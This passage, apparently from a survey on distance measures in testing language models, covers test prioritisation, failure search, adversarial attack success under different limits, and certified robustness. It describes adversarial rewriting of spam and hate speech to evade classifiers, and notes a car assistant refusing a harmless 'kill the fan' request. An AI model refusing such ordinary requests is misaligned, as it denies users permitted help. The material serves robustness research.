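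Compression distance improved on random order by an average of 7.24% (p = 0.007), a relative gain equal to about 3.6 points on the 100-point scale. Test set diameter improved on it by 7.0% (p = 0.014), while the 2-gram and Sentence-BERT distances produced no statistically significant gain. Because the trial compared four methods with random order, a strict correction would multiply each p-value by four. Compression distance would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.028), but test set diameter would narrowly miss it (p = 0.056).

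Results varied widely between tasks. Compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, and five tasks accounted for two-thirds of its net gain. Its median gain was only a little over one point. The next table shows the APFD for six tasks, including some of the largest gains and losses.

| Task | Test set diameter | Compression | 2-grams | Sentence-BERT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
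| Counting objects in a description | 80.8 | 60.3 | 51.7 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Following directions | 75.8 | 82.6 | 67.3 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Balancing brackets | 71.6 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Sorting DBpedia descriptions into categories | 50.8 | 51.9 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 44.7 | 45.9 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 37.2 | 35.6 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

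Yoon and colleagues suggest that sentence embeddings represent some of these inputs badly. The bracket task, for instance, consists of strings of symbols with no ordinary meaning. On DBpedia descriptions, which do differ in meaning, Sentence-BERT found failures much sooner than compression distance did. The same pattern appears across the two collections, with Sentence-BERT gaining an average of 2.4 points over random order on the P3 tasks but losing 1.4 on those from BIG-Bench Hard.

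The score of 26.1 for object counting is so far below 50 that the Sentence-BERT distance must have contained information about the failures. Running the same tests in reverse order would have scored 73.9. The failing inputs were apparently close to one another or to inputs already run, so the method left them until late. A tester cannot know this before seeing results.

Text length may explain part of the success of compression distance. A short text and a long one tend to be far apart by this measure, so the method may run unusually long inputs early, and longer lists and directions are probably harder for a model. Running the longest inputs first might therefore work just as well on these tasks, but the trial did not include that comparison.

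### The cost of choosing tests

Each candidate must be compared with every test already chosen. With k candidates per round, choosing n tests takes about k × n²/2 distance calculations, so doubling the number of tests quadruples the work. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) recounts Arcuri and Briand's objection that this work often outweighs the benefit.

The objection is weaker for language models, because each run of the model is slow. Yoon and colleagues took 67 seconds to select 500 tests by compression distance from 1,000 news texts averaging 257 characters, or about 0.13 seconds per selected test. Test set diameter took 1,648 seconds, since it has to start from the full pool. They report 44 seconds for Sentence-BERT and 9 for 2-grams, but those calculations ran in parallel on a graphics processor, while the compression ran on a single thread.

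Biagiola and colleagues avoid the pairwise comparisons by keeping a running count of the short fragments, or q-grams, in all earlier tests and comparing each candidate only with that count. On six web applications, their method covered four times as many distinct targets as random testing and 3.5 times as many as the distance-based version. They did not test language models.

### More failures or more kinds of failure?

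APFD counts every failing input equally, so ten examples of one mistake raise the score as much as ten different mistakes. In conventional software testing, similar failures usually come from the same fault, so testers try not to collect them. Yoon and colleagues argue that repeated failures can help a prompt developer. On the DBpedia task, for example, two failing inputs described companies with offices in several places, and the model classified both as buildings. Either failure alone might look like an accident, but together they suggest that the prompt needs a clearer instruction about companies.

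They therefore tried a version that measures distance only from tests the model had passed. It doesn't avoid texts similar to known failures, so it can find more failures of the same kind. With compression distance, this version improved the score on 32 of the 46 tasks, by an average of 0.96%. It was also faster because it compared fewer texts.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) instead steers the search away from known failures. It builds on *STELLAR* (2026), a genetic search that describes each test by features such as politeness, subject and spelling errors. A language model turns the features into a request, the system under test answers it, and another model judges the answer. Because STELLAR rewards only failure, it tends to return to regions where it has already found many failures.

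The new version keeps an archive of failures. It scores tests higher the farther their embeddings are from the nearest archived failure, and adds a new failure only if that distance exceeds 0.2. It also regularly replaces the least useful tests, either with random tests or with the test in a random batch that is farthest from the archive. The second option is the selection step of adaptive random testing, except that it measures distance only from failures.

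Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests on five systems: a safety test of chatbots, two navigation assistants for cars and two assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. To measure how varied each method's failures were, they pooled the failures from all methods and clustered them by embedding. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and calculated the share of clusters these covered. The table gives averages over three language models for one of the navigation assistants.

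| Search method | Failures found in two hours | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search without the archive | 136 | 75% |
| With the archive and random replacements | 89 | 84% |
| With the archive and farthest replacements | 91 | 86% |
| Random sampling | 50 | 82% |

Across all five systems, average coverage was 72% without the archive and 78% with the archive and farthest replacements. The distance therefore made the failures more varied, but the search found fewer of them. Random sampling also covered 78%, and on the safety test it covered more clusters than any other method. The guided search usually finds more failures than random sampling in the same time. Because the comparison uses equal samples, it measures variety per failure, and the guided search may reach more clusters in total.

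These clusters may not correspond to distinct defects. They come from embeddings, so a search that maximises embedding distance has a built-in advantage on this measure. Sorokin and colleagues showed clusters from one car-control system to an expert with seven years' experience of such assistants. The expert found all the failures realistic but recommended merging related clusters, which left six types. The most common was carrying out only part of a request, and a rarer one was refusing a harmless request because it contained "kill the fan".

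The expert reviewed failures from one system and did not rank them by how much they would harm or annoy drivers. A cluster count gives an unnecessary question the same weight as a false confirmation that the headlights are off. Some reported failures may be judging errors, because the automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an F1 score of only 0.71 on navigation answers.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

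Two edits can be almost the same size by ordinary distance measures but affect a model very differently. *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news item about Apple recalling laptop batteries. TextFooler replaced five words, including "Apple" with "Mitt", and a BERT classifier changed its label from science and technology to business. Five random replacements, including "Apple" with "Overcast", left the label unchanged. Both similarity measures rated the text that changed the label slightly closer to the original (0.951 versus 0.947 with BERTScore, and 0.889 versus 0.880 with the Universal Sentence Encoder).

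Li and colleagues instead measure an edit by the amount of continuous noise that would disturb the model equally. If f(S) is the list of numbers the classifier outputs for the original text S, and S′ is the edited text, the shift is

Γ = ‖f(S′) − f(S)‖ / (‖f(S′)‖ × ‖f(S)‖).

A program then searches for noise in the embeddings of S that causes the same shift. It starts with a ball of radius zero and widens it by 0.01 at a time. At each radius, it runs up to 15 steps of PGD, the image attack, to find the most damaging noise. When the shift comes within 0.005 of Γ, the program records the radius ε as the strength of the edit. If the noise causes too large a shift, the program discards the example.

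This search needs the model's gradients and many runs per edit, so Li and colleagues trained a second network, PerturbScorer, to predict ε from the text alone. In its input, each new word follows the word it replaces, as in "it would recall [reminds]". The table shows the Spearman correlation between ε and each measure for an ordinary BERT classifier.

| Texts and edits | Number of edits | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder | PerturbScorer |
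|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random words | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| News, random words | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| News, TextFooler | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The general-purpose distances do fairly well, partly because the number of replaced words varied widely, from 1 to 30 in the film reviews and from 1 to 15 in the news, and almost any distance can separate one replacement from thirty. Comparing edits of the same size would be a fairer test for someone working with a fixed limit.

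PerturbScorer's lead depends on training data similar to the test data. When Li and colleagues trained it on news and tested it on film reviews with random replacements, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.64. Counting edits also gave 0.64, and BERTScore gave 0.77. Training PerturbScorer on film reviews with TextFooler edits gave 0.75 on the same test. The original figures may also be too high, because Li and colleagues divided the altered texts, not the originals, between training and testing, so different versions of one review could appear in both.

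PerturbScorer also does not measure whether the output should have changed. It predicts sensitivity, so testers still need to check outputs against the correct answers to identify failures. The experiments covered only BERT classifiers, so they do not show whether the method works for large language models.

### Ranking inputs by distortion

Some inputs are more fragile than others under edits of the same size. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, try to find the fragile ones without making any edits. They represent each input in a dataset by one vector from the model's first layer and another from its last. For two inputs p and q, they compare the distances between these vectors:

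γ(p, q) = d_last(p, q) / d_first(p, q).

A ratio γ above 1 means the model moves the two inputs farther apart, and a ratio below 1 means it moves them closer together. An input's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. A neighbour contributes 2, the lowest possible value, when its ratio is 1, and 8.125 when its ratio is either 2 or 1/2, so stretching and squeezing count equally. Cheng and colleagues measure both distances through a graph that links nearby inputs, which makes the calculation fast enough for large datasets.

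To test the ranking, they took the 1% of inputs with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest, and edited both groups by equal Levenshtein distances. They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's output embeddings before and after the edits. For BERT on short film reviews, the similarity averaged 0.991 in the low-scoring group and 0.871 in the high-scoring group. For GPT-2 on the same reviews, the averages were 0.999 and 0.915. The gap was smaller in some other cases, such as Llama 2 7B on pairs of sentences, where the averages were 0.993 and 0.984.

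Cheng and colleagues also compared their score with two simpler rankings, one based on straight-line distance between embeddings and one on the model's local sensitivity to its input (the Jacobian). On film reviews edited with synonyms, with GPT-2 as the model, their score separated the groups by 0.021. The simpler rankings had gaps of 0.003 and 0.0001 in the wrong direction, meaning that the inputs they ranked as fragile moved slightly less.

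This is good evidence that the score separates the two extremes, but it does not show how well the score ranks the other 98% of inputs. An embedding can also move without changing the answer, and a small move can change the label of an input near the boundary between two classes. Cheng and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often on the highest-scoring 1% of inputs than on random ones, but that 1% is only about five of the 520 requests in the test.

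### Measuring the response instead of the input

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's errors from a distance between its responses. It uses templates for word problems in which names, objects and numbers can change while the solution method stays the same. A program calculates the correct answer for each version, so even changing the numbers causes no false alarms.

For each template, they collect up to 200 responses in which the model solved other versions correctly. They then measure how far a new response lies from this set. One measure is the Levenshtein distance in tokens to the nearest correct response, divided by the length of the longer one. The other uses the average internal vector H of the response:

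distance = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ).

Here μ is the average of the vectors for the correct responses, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where correct responses hardly vary.

Mondorf and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 versions of problems from each of three collections. The table gives each measure's AUC for telling wrong responses from right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

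| Measure | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity of the problem | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Levenshtein distance between responses predicts failure nearly as well as the distance between internal vectors. Correct solutions to one template follow the same steps in similar words, so a response that is worded differently is often wrong. This result does not show how well Levenshtein distance between two inputs predicts failure. The tester also has to run the model to get the response, so using this distance does not avoid that run.

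It can, however, guide a search for harder versions of a problem, because it shows which of two correct responses is closer to being wrong. The search changes one name, object or number at a time and shortlists the results by an input distance, which takes less compute. This distance compares a version's average token embedding with those of problems the model solved. The search then runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the versions whose responses have the largest Mahalanobis distance.

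On school mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B was 9.0% lower on the versions found this way than on the original problems, and 2.2% lower on the same number of random versions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. The search therefore finds failures efficiently, but these drops do not estimate how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because the search deliberately collects hard cases.

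Some of these cases may also be inherently harder. Larger or less convenient numbers make the arithmetic more difficult without changing the solution steps, and Mondorf and colleagues found that responses at medium distances typically contained small arithmetic errors. To tell weak arithmetic from sensitivity to irrelevant details, a tester could keep the numbers fixed and let the search change only the names and objects.

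## How much does a robustness score depend on the distance chosen?

A robustness score can depend more on the distance and the limit set on it than on the attack. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues cut one attack's success rate on long film reviews from 85% to 14% only by tightening the limits on how it could change the text. Changing the distance can also reverse the ranking of two models.

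Testers most often use the distance to limit their search for altered texts, so it determines which texts can count as failures. Some scores instead divide the change in the output by the distance between the inputs, so an error after a small edit counts for more than one after a large edit. Testers also report distances after an attack as evidence that the altered texts stayed close to the originals.

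In all three uses, the choice of distance can change which model looks more robust. Suppose two models correctly label "the film is good" as positive. Model A mislabels it only when at least three words contain typos, and model B mislabels it only when "movie" replaces "film". The output change is 1 if the label changes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Closest text that causes an error | thr filn is goid | the movie is good |
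| Characters changed | 3 | 5 |
| Words changed | 3 | 1 |
| Fails within a limit of 4 characters? | yes | no |
| Fails within a limit of 2 words? | no | yes |
| Output change per character changed | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Output change per word changed | 0.33 | 1 |

Model B is more robust if distance is counted in characters, and model A is more robust if it is counted in words. A tester who mainly expects typing errors should prefer model B, and one who expects people to choose different words should prefer model A.

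### Matching the limit to human judgment

Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints. They illustrate four kinds of constraint with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the meaning stays the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates this.
- Grammaticality: the change adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
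- Overlap: the two texts share most of their characters. Heavily garbled spelling, such as "5umm3r's", violates this.
- Non-suspicion: readers do not suspect that anyone altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" might make them suspicious, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

The constraints on an attack depend on its purpose. People who download a pirated document may not care that someone has altered it, so an attack on a piracy filter can ignore non-suspicion. A change that preserves the meaning can also change the correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

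Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and an earlier genetic attack. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's than in the originals.

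They used further human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. The cosine between the counter-fitted vectors of a word and its replacement had to be at least 0.9, up from 0.5. The cosine between the embeddings of the original and altered texts had to be at least 0.98, and the altered text could not contain any new errors detected by the grammar checker. The search method stayed the same. The table gives the results for attacks on BERT classifiers.

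| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, simple | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, varied | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

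With the stricter thresholds, the success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The original rates clearly overstate how often the attack found a valid adversarial example. The strict rates probably understate how often one exists, because thresholds this high also reject some texts that have kept their meaning, and because the search tried only synonyms and so could not find failures on typos or full paraphrases.

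The threshold for single words caused most of the fall. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two limits, the success rate rose to 87.1% on long film reviews, 74.6% on Yelp reviews and 52.9% on short film reviews. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.98 between whole texts therefore hardly restricts an attack on a long review, probably because changing a few words barely moves its embedding. Removing only the whole-text threshold raised the success rate to between 23% and 45% on the three kinds of review, and removing only the grammar check raised it by at most about one percentage point.

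The limits had also distorted the comparison of the two attacks' published success rates, which made TextFooler's search method look better than the genetic attack's. Under equal limits on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the original limits and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. Changing the search method moved the success rate by 1 to 4 points, compared with more than 80 for changing the limits. The genetic search also needed at least 40 times as many runs of the model.

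### Thresholds on a judge's score

Attacks on newer models can limit the distance between texts with a language model's similarity rating instead of a cosine. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) asked a model to rate the similarity of each rewritten text to its original from 1 to 10. They had found that the Universal Sentence Encoder gave a cosine of 0.82 to a pair of sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other calling it a complete failure. GPT-4o rated the same pair 1. The next table shows how often their attack succeeded at two minimum ratings. In each case, the same model wrote the texts, rated their similarity and was the target of the attack.

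| Texts | GPT-4o, minimum 5 | GPT-4o, minimum 7 | Llama 3 70B, minimum 5 | Llama 3 70B, minimum 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
| False news claims | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

A higher minimum can only exclude texts, so the two increases for GPT-4o must come from random variation between runs. With about 100 texts per test, such variation can produce differences of a few points, but Llama's fall of 22 points on spam is too large to explain this way. Llama also rated dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or more, so any minimum from 3 to 6 would have had the same effect.

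The high success rates on hate speech are misleading because many rewrites probably changed the correct label. In one published example, the model was told to remove any offensive language from a tweet, and it replaced an insult with "this person". A classifier that stops flagging the rewritten tweet may well be right. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewritten texts were often less aggressive than the originals. GPT-4o still gave its successful rewrites of hate speech an average similarity of 8.6, because it was asked how similar the texts were, not whether the rewrite was still hateful.

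### Dividing the output change by the input change

A ratio avoids the need to choose a radius. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, define the gain of an altered text x′ as

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′),

where D_in is a distance between inputs and D_out is a distance between outputs. A large edit may change the output a great deal without producing a high gain. This is reasonable, since a large edit often changes the correct answer too. To judge whether a gain is unusually high, they compare it with the gain between pairs of ordinary texts from the same dataset.

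One experiment used two input distances and two output distances to test a sentiment classifier on texts altered by a HotFlip attack. The input distances were the number of words changed and the cosine distance between InferSent embeddings. The first output distance was 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise, and the second was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved.

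| Input distance | Output distance | Average gain, ordinary pairs | Average gain, attacks | Confidence bounds, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | label change | 1.18 | 22.6 | −3.96 to 42.5 |
| InferSent | divergence | 0.85 | 13.75 | −1.93 to 25.32 |
| Words changed | label change | 0.018 | 0.241 | 0.227 to 0.255 |
| Words changed | divergence | 0.008 | 0.121 | 0.115 to 0.127 |

Measuring distance with InferSent instead of words multiplies the gain by about 100, so a gain can't be interpreted unless the tester states both distances. Dividing the attacks' gain by the gain for ordinary pairs removes most of this difference, leaving ratios of 13 to 19 in all four rows. But the bounds for InferSent are very wide and include negative values, which are impossible for a ratio of distances. A few texts with an input distance near zero probably dominate the average.

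The ratio can become extreme, as it did in an attack on a program that summarises news. The attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a sentence about a government. The InferSent distance between the two inputs rounded to 0.00, while the summaries were 0.46 apart. Henderson and colleagues add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gave a gain of 4,694. Adding 0.001 instead would have given about 460, so the score depends almost entirely on an arbitrary constant. The ratio was also highest for an edit that changed the sentence's meaning in a way the input distance did not reflect.

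Ivankay and colleagues use a similar ratio to test explanations of a classifier's decisions. An explanation here gives each word a number for how much it contributed to the predicted label. For a text s, the robustness constant is

k(s) = max d(A(s′), A(s)) / d_in(s′, s),

where A is the explanation, d_in is the distance between the two texts, and the maximum covers nearby texts s′ with the same predicted label. If r is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers, then d = (1 − r)/2. A high k means that a slight rewording can change the explanation a great deal.

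In the earlier example, "hit the delete key", r was −0.05 and the sentence similarity was 0.98. These rounded figures give k = 0.525/0.02 ≈ 26, while Ivankay and colleagues report 30. A similarity that rounds to 0.98 can be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, so k could be anywhere from 21 to 35. Small errors in a sentence encoder therefore change k most for subtle edits, which testers most want to measure. For "newspaper the delete key", with a similarity of 0.80 and an r of 0.6, k was only 1.1.

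The choice of input distance also affected their comparison of two attacks. They summarised each attack by the area under the curve of k against the share of words changed. When they measured distance with sentence encoders, this area was typically 30% to 50% larger for their own attack than for an older one. It was 50% to 150% larger when they used the relative rise in perplexity as the distance. Perplexity may favour their attack because the attack takes its replacement words from a language model, and another language model tends to assign those words high probability too.

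### Distances reported after the attack

Recent work still reports many of the older measures. The July 2026 study *LBA* reports the Universal Sentence Encoder cosine, the share of words changed, the rise in grammatical errors and the perplexity. Sultana and colleagues report both cosine and BERTScore, although they consider them unsuitable for limiting an attack.

In *LBA*, the label-only attacks all start from the same altered texts and have the same success rate, so they differ only on the quality measures. With 150 queries per short film review, the new attack changed 12.1% of the words and its closest rival changed 14.4%. Their cosine similarities were nearly equal, at 0.8741 and 0.8735. The new attack's search rewards changing fewer words, making fewer grammatical errors, and achieving lower perplexity and higher cosine similarity, so its good results on these measures are partly due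 to its design.

The label checks were less favourable for short texts. GPT-4o assigned the original label to 66% of the short reviews altered with a budget of 50 queries each, compared with 92% of the unaltered ones. For long film reviews, with a budget of 400 queries, the figures were 92% and 93%. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews of each length, made with somewhat larger budgets. They chose the original label for 70% of the short reviews and 91% of the long ones.

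The attack succeeded on 93.6% of short reviews at the budget used for the volunteers' texts. The volunteers gave about three in ten of those texts a different label from the original, and excluding that share would reduce the success rate to about 66%. This correction is rough, because people would probably disagree with the dataset's labels on some unaltered reviews too. Still, a tester could not have inferred the volunteers' different labels from the texts' average cosine similarity of 0.87.

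### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues group their perturbations by type instead of setting one distance limit for all of them. The next table shows the accuracy lost to the most harmful perturbation of each type, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks before and after the question.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
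|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Like the two invented models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 swap places when the type of edit changes. GPT-5 lost less accuracy from padding, and Claude lost less from typos. Edit distance is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. A paraphrase usually changes far more characters than a pair of quotation marks, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy less than padding did for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, may have made some questions easier by standardising the language. Distance is more informative within one type of edit, as accuracy fell fairly steadily when the number of typos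 increased.

According to the checks, nearly all of these edits kept the task the same, so most of the losses are probably real failures, as when doubled spaces flipped answers in *perturber*. But the scoring method can still exaggerate the losses. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rigid answer-extraction rules can make a model appear more sensitive to its prompt than it is.

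Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score that doesn't use a distance. They record whether the model answers each question correctly under each perturbation, then split the variance of these results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model answering the same question correctly under one perturbation and incorrectly under another. Brittleness is the second part's share of the total variance. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This score depends on the choice of perturbations instead, because adding many harmless ones would usually lower it.

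### Rewritten prompts

Embedding distance can rank edits in nearly the opposite order from their effect on the task. For *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 12,000 instructions in ten ways each. The rewrites closest to the originals, at an average distance of 0.07, made the instruction vaguer with words such as "roughly" or "if applicable". The farthest, at 0.36, had typos and irregular spacing, even though a reader can usually correct a typo and adding "roughly" can change what counts as a good answer.

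Xie and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the task unchanged and relied on it to do so. Qwen-plus answered all the prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. The scoring prompt contained only the original instruction, so an answer that correctly followed a vaguer rewrite could lose points for not meeting the stricter original. The scoring prompt also included instructions to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences, which probably increased the measured sensitivity.

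Their main finding is that instructions with higher average scores also have less variable scores. A straight line relating the two accounts for 70% of the variation in the averages. Some of this relation is arithmetic, because a single bad answer lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, however the instruction is worded. If all 11 answers score 90, the standard deviation is 0. If one of them drops to 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16.

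They also tried to make prompts more stable by adding technical terms and explicit directions. For programming tasks, this cut the standard deviation of the judge's scores from 13.0 to 7.7. But it also made some tasks more specific. In their example, a request for a function to sort a list became a request that named QuickSort. Answers to the new request should vary less even if the model is no less sensitive to wording.

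### Robot instructions

A small edit can have a much larger effect when a model controls a robot. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In simulation, the model π0.5 turned on a stove in all 50 runs with "switch on the stove" but in only one of 50 with "switch on the hot plate". In another test, "fire up the stove" succeeded every time, while "turn on the stove" succeeded 6% of the time. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi", a Levenshtein distance of 1, raised the success rate by 44 percentage points in one task.

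Watts and Cui checked whether the edits had kept the task the same. A word such as "bottle" can refer to several objects in a scene, so they removed cases in which the less successful wording was ambiguous. This eliminated 8 of the 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5. "Fire up the stove" and "turn on the stove" name the same object, so ambiguity about the object cannot explain the difference in their success rates.

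These are extreme cases from a search for large effects. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they expect about 21 to appear significant by chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference between 50 successes and one, but it may account for some of the smaller effects. Ordinary rewordings did much less harm on average. On tasks from the model's final stage of training, π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time with natural rewordings written by another model. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) likewise found that rewording an object's name changed π0.5's average success rate by no more than 5 points over 13 tasks, although it lowered the success rates of two other robot models much more.

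For robots, unchanged behaviour can be a failure. Watts and Cui cite earlier tests in which robot models completed their tasks despite nonsensical instructions by repeating a memorised movement. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes models that still favoured the original object after the instruction named a different one. A test that only checked whether behaviour stayed the same after a one-word edit would count this as robustness.

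## Which distances allow robustness to be proved?

Researchers have proved robustness for actual texts under Hamming distance, Levenshtein distance, or word substitutions from a list of allowed synonyms. They have also proved it for balls in embedding space, though such a ball may contain hardly any real sentences. None of these methods covers every text that means the same as the original.

A proof has to hold for every input in a set, so the set needs an exact definition. A program can check whether a text is within two word replacements of "the film is good", but there is no such exact test for whether two texts mean the same thing. A tester could define the set with a sentence encoder, for instance as every text whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.9. This definition is exact, but the tester would have to run the encoder on each text to see whether it qualifies, and there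 are far too many texts. With a surface distance, the allowed edits are known in advance, so a proof can cover all of them together.

### What each guarantee covers

The table shows four kinds of set around "the film is good", with a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

| Set | Allowed changes | Other texts covered | An ordinary change outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym lists | "movie" for "film", "nice" for "good" | 3 | the film is goood |
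| Hamming ball, radius 1 | replace any one word | 199,996 | the film is really good |
| Levenshtein ball in words, radius 1 | replace, add or remove any one word | 449,996 | I enjoyed watching it |
| Embedding ball | move the embeddings by up to the radius | possibly none | most changes, if the radius is small |

Synonym lists exclude typos and any synonyms their compilers left out. Hamming balls exclude every text of a different length, so, as *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out, inserting a single word escapes any certificate that covers only replacements. Levenshtein balls include insertions and deletions, but a full paraphrase is far outside any radius anyone has certified.

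The Hamming and Levenshtein balls also contain "the film is bad", so a good sentiment classifier should have a certified radius of 0 here. A large certified radius is desirable only if editing a few words cannot change the correct label, as in a long article on one topic.

### Interval bound propagation

If ten words in a review each have four allowed synonyms, there are 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million possible texts. Interval bound propagation covers all of them in one calculation:

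1. For each position, take the embeddings of all the allowed words and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box.
2. Pass the ranges through the network layer by layer. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite ends.
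3. Check whether the correct label's score is higher than every other label's score throughout the final ranges.

In the earlier toy model, "good" is at (1.0, 2.0), "nice" at (1.3, 2.4) and "bad" at (1.6, 1.2). Suppose the margin, the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative", is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. It equals 1.0 for "good", 1.2 for "nice" and −1.8 for "bad". If "nice" may replace "good", the ranges that cover both words are 1.0 to 1.3 for x₁ and 2.0 to 2.4 for x₂. The lowest possible margin over these ranges is −2 × 1.3 + 2 × 2.0 − 1 = 0.4. Because this is above zero, it proves that the replacement cannot change the prediction from "positive" to "negative".

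The proof can fail even if the classifier handles every allowed word correctly. Suppose "superb", at (1.8, 3.0), is added to the list. Its margin is 1.4, but the box now includes the point (1.8, 2.0), where the margin is −0.6. No word has that embedding, but the proof fails because it must cover every point in the box.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why the method fails for a Hamming ball. If any word may replace any other, the range at each position has to include the whole vocabulary. Even if the attacker may change only one position, the box allows all of them to change at once, so it contains every sentence of the same length. Insertions and deletions are also a problem because the method assumes a fixed length.

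A workaround is to run the first layers of the network on each neighbouring text separately and build the box from the results. With single-character edits, this takes up to 33,742 runs for a short film review and 85,686 for a news item. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests, this method was slightly slower than running the whole classifier on every neighbour, which gives an exact answer.

### Lipschitz bounds

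A Lipschitz bound limits how much one edit can change a score. If the margin is m and one edit changes it by at most L, the label cannot change in fewer than m/L edits. For example, if m = 2.3 and L = 0.5, four edits lower the margin by at most 2.0 and leave at least 0.3. Five edits could lower it by up to 2.5, so the certified radius is 4 edits.

LipsLev, a method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, calculates L for Levenshtein distance in characters. It finds a bound for each layer and multiplies the bounds together. Levenshtein distance applies only to symbols, so between layers the method uses ERP distance, a version for sequences of vectors. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length.

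For a network with one convolutional layer, which reads short runs of characters, L is the product of three numbers. The first is the larger of the greatest embedding length and the greatest distance between two embeddings. The second measures the size of the convolutional weights, and the third measures the difference between the final weights for the two labels. In a toy vocabulary of "good", "nice" and "bad", the first number is 2.73, the length of the embedding of "nice". If the other two were 0.5 and 0.4, L would be about 0.55, and a margin of 2.3 would again guarantee robustness to four edits.

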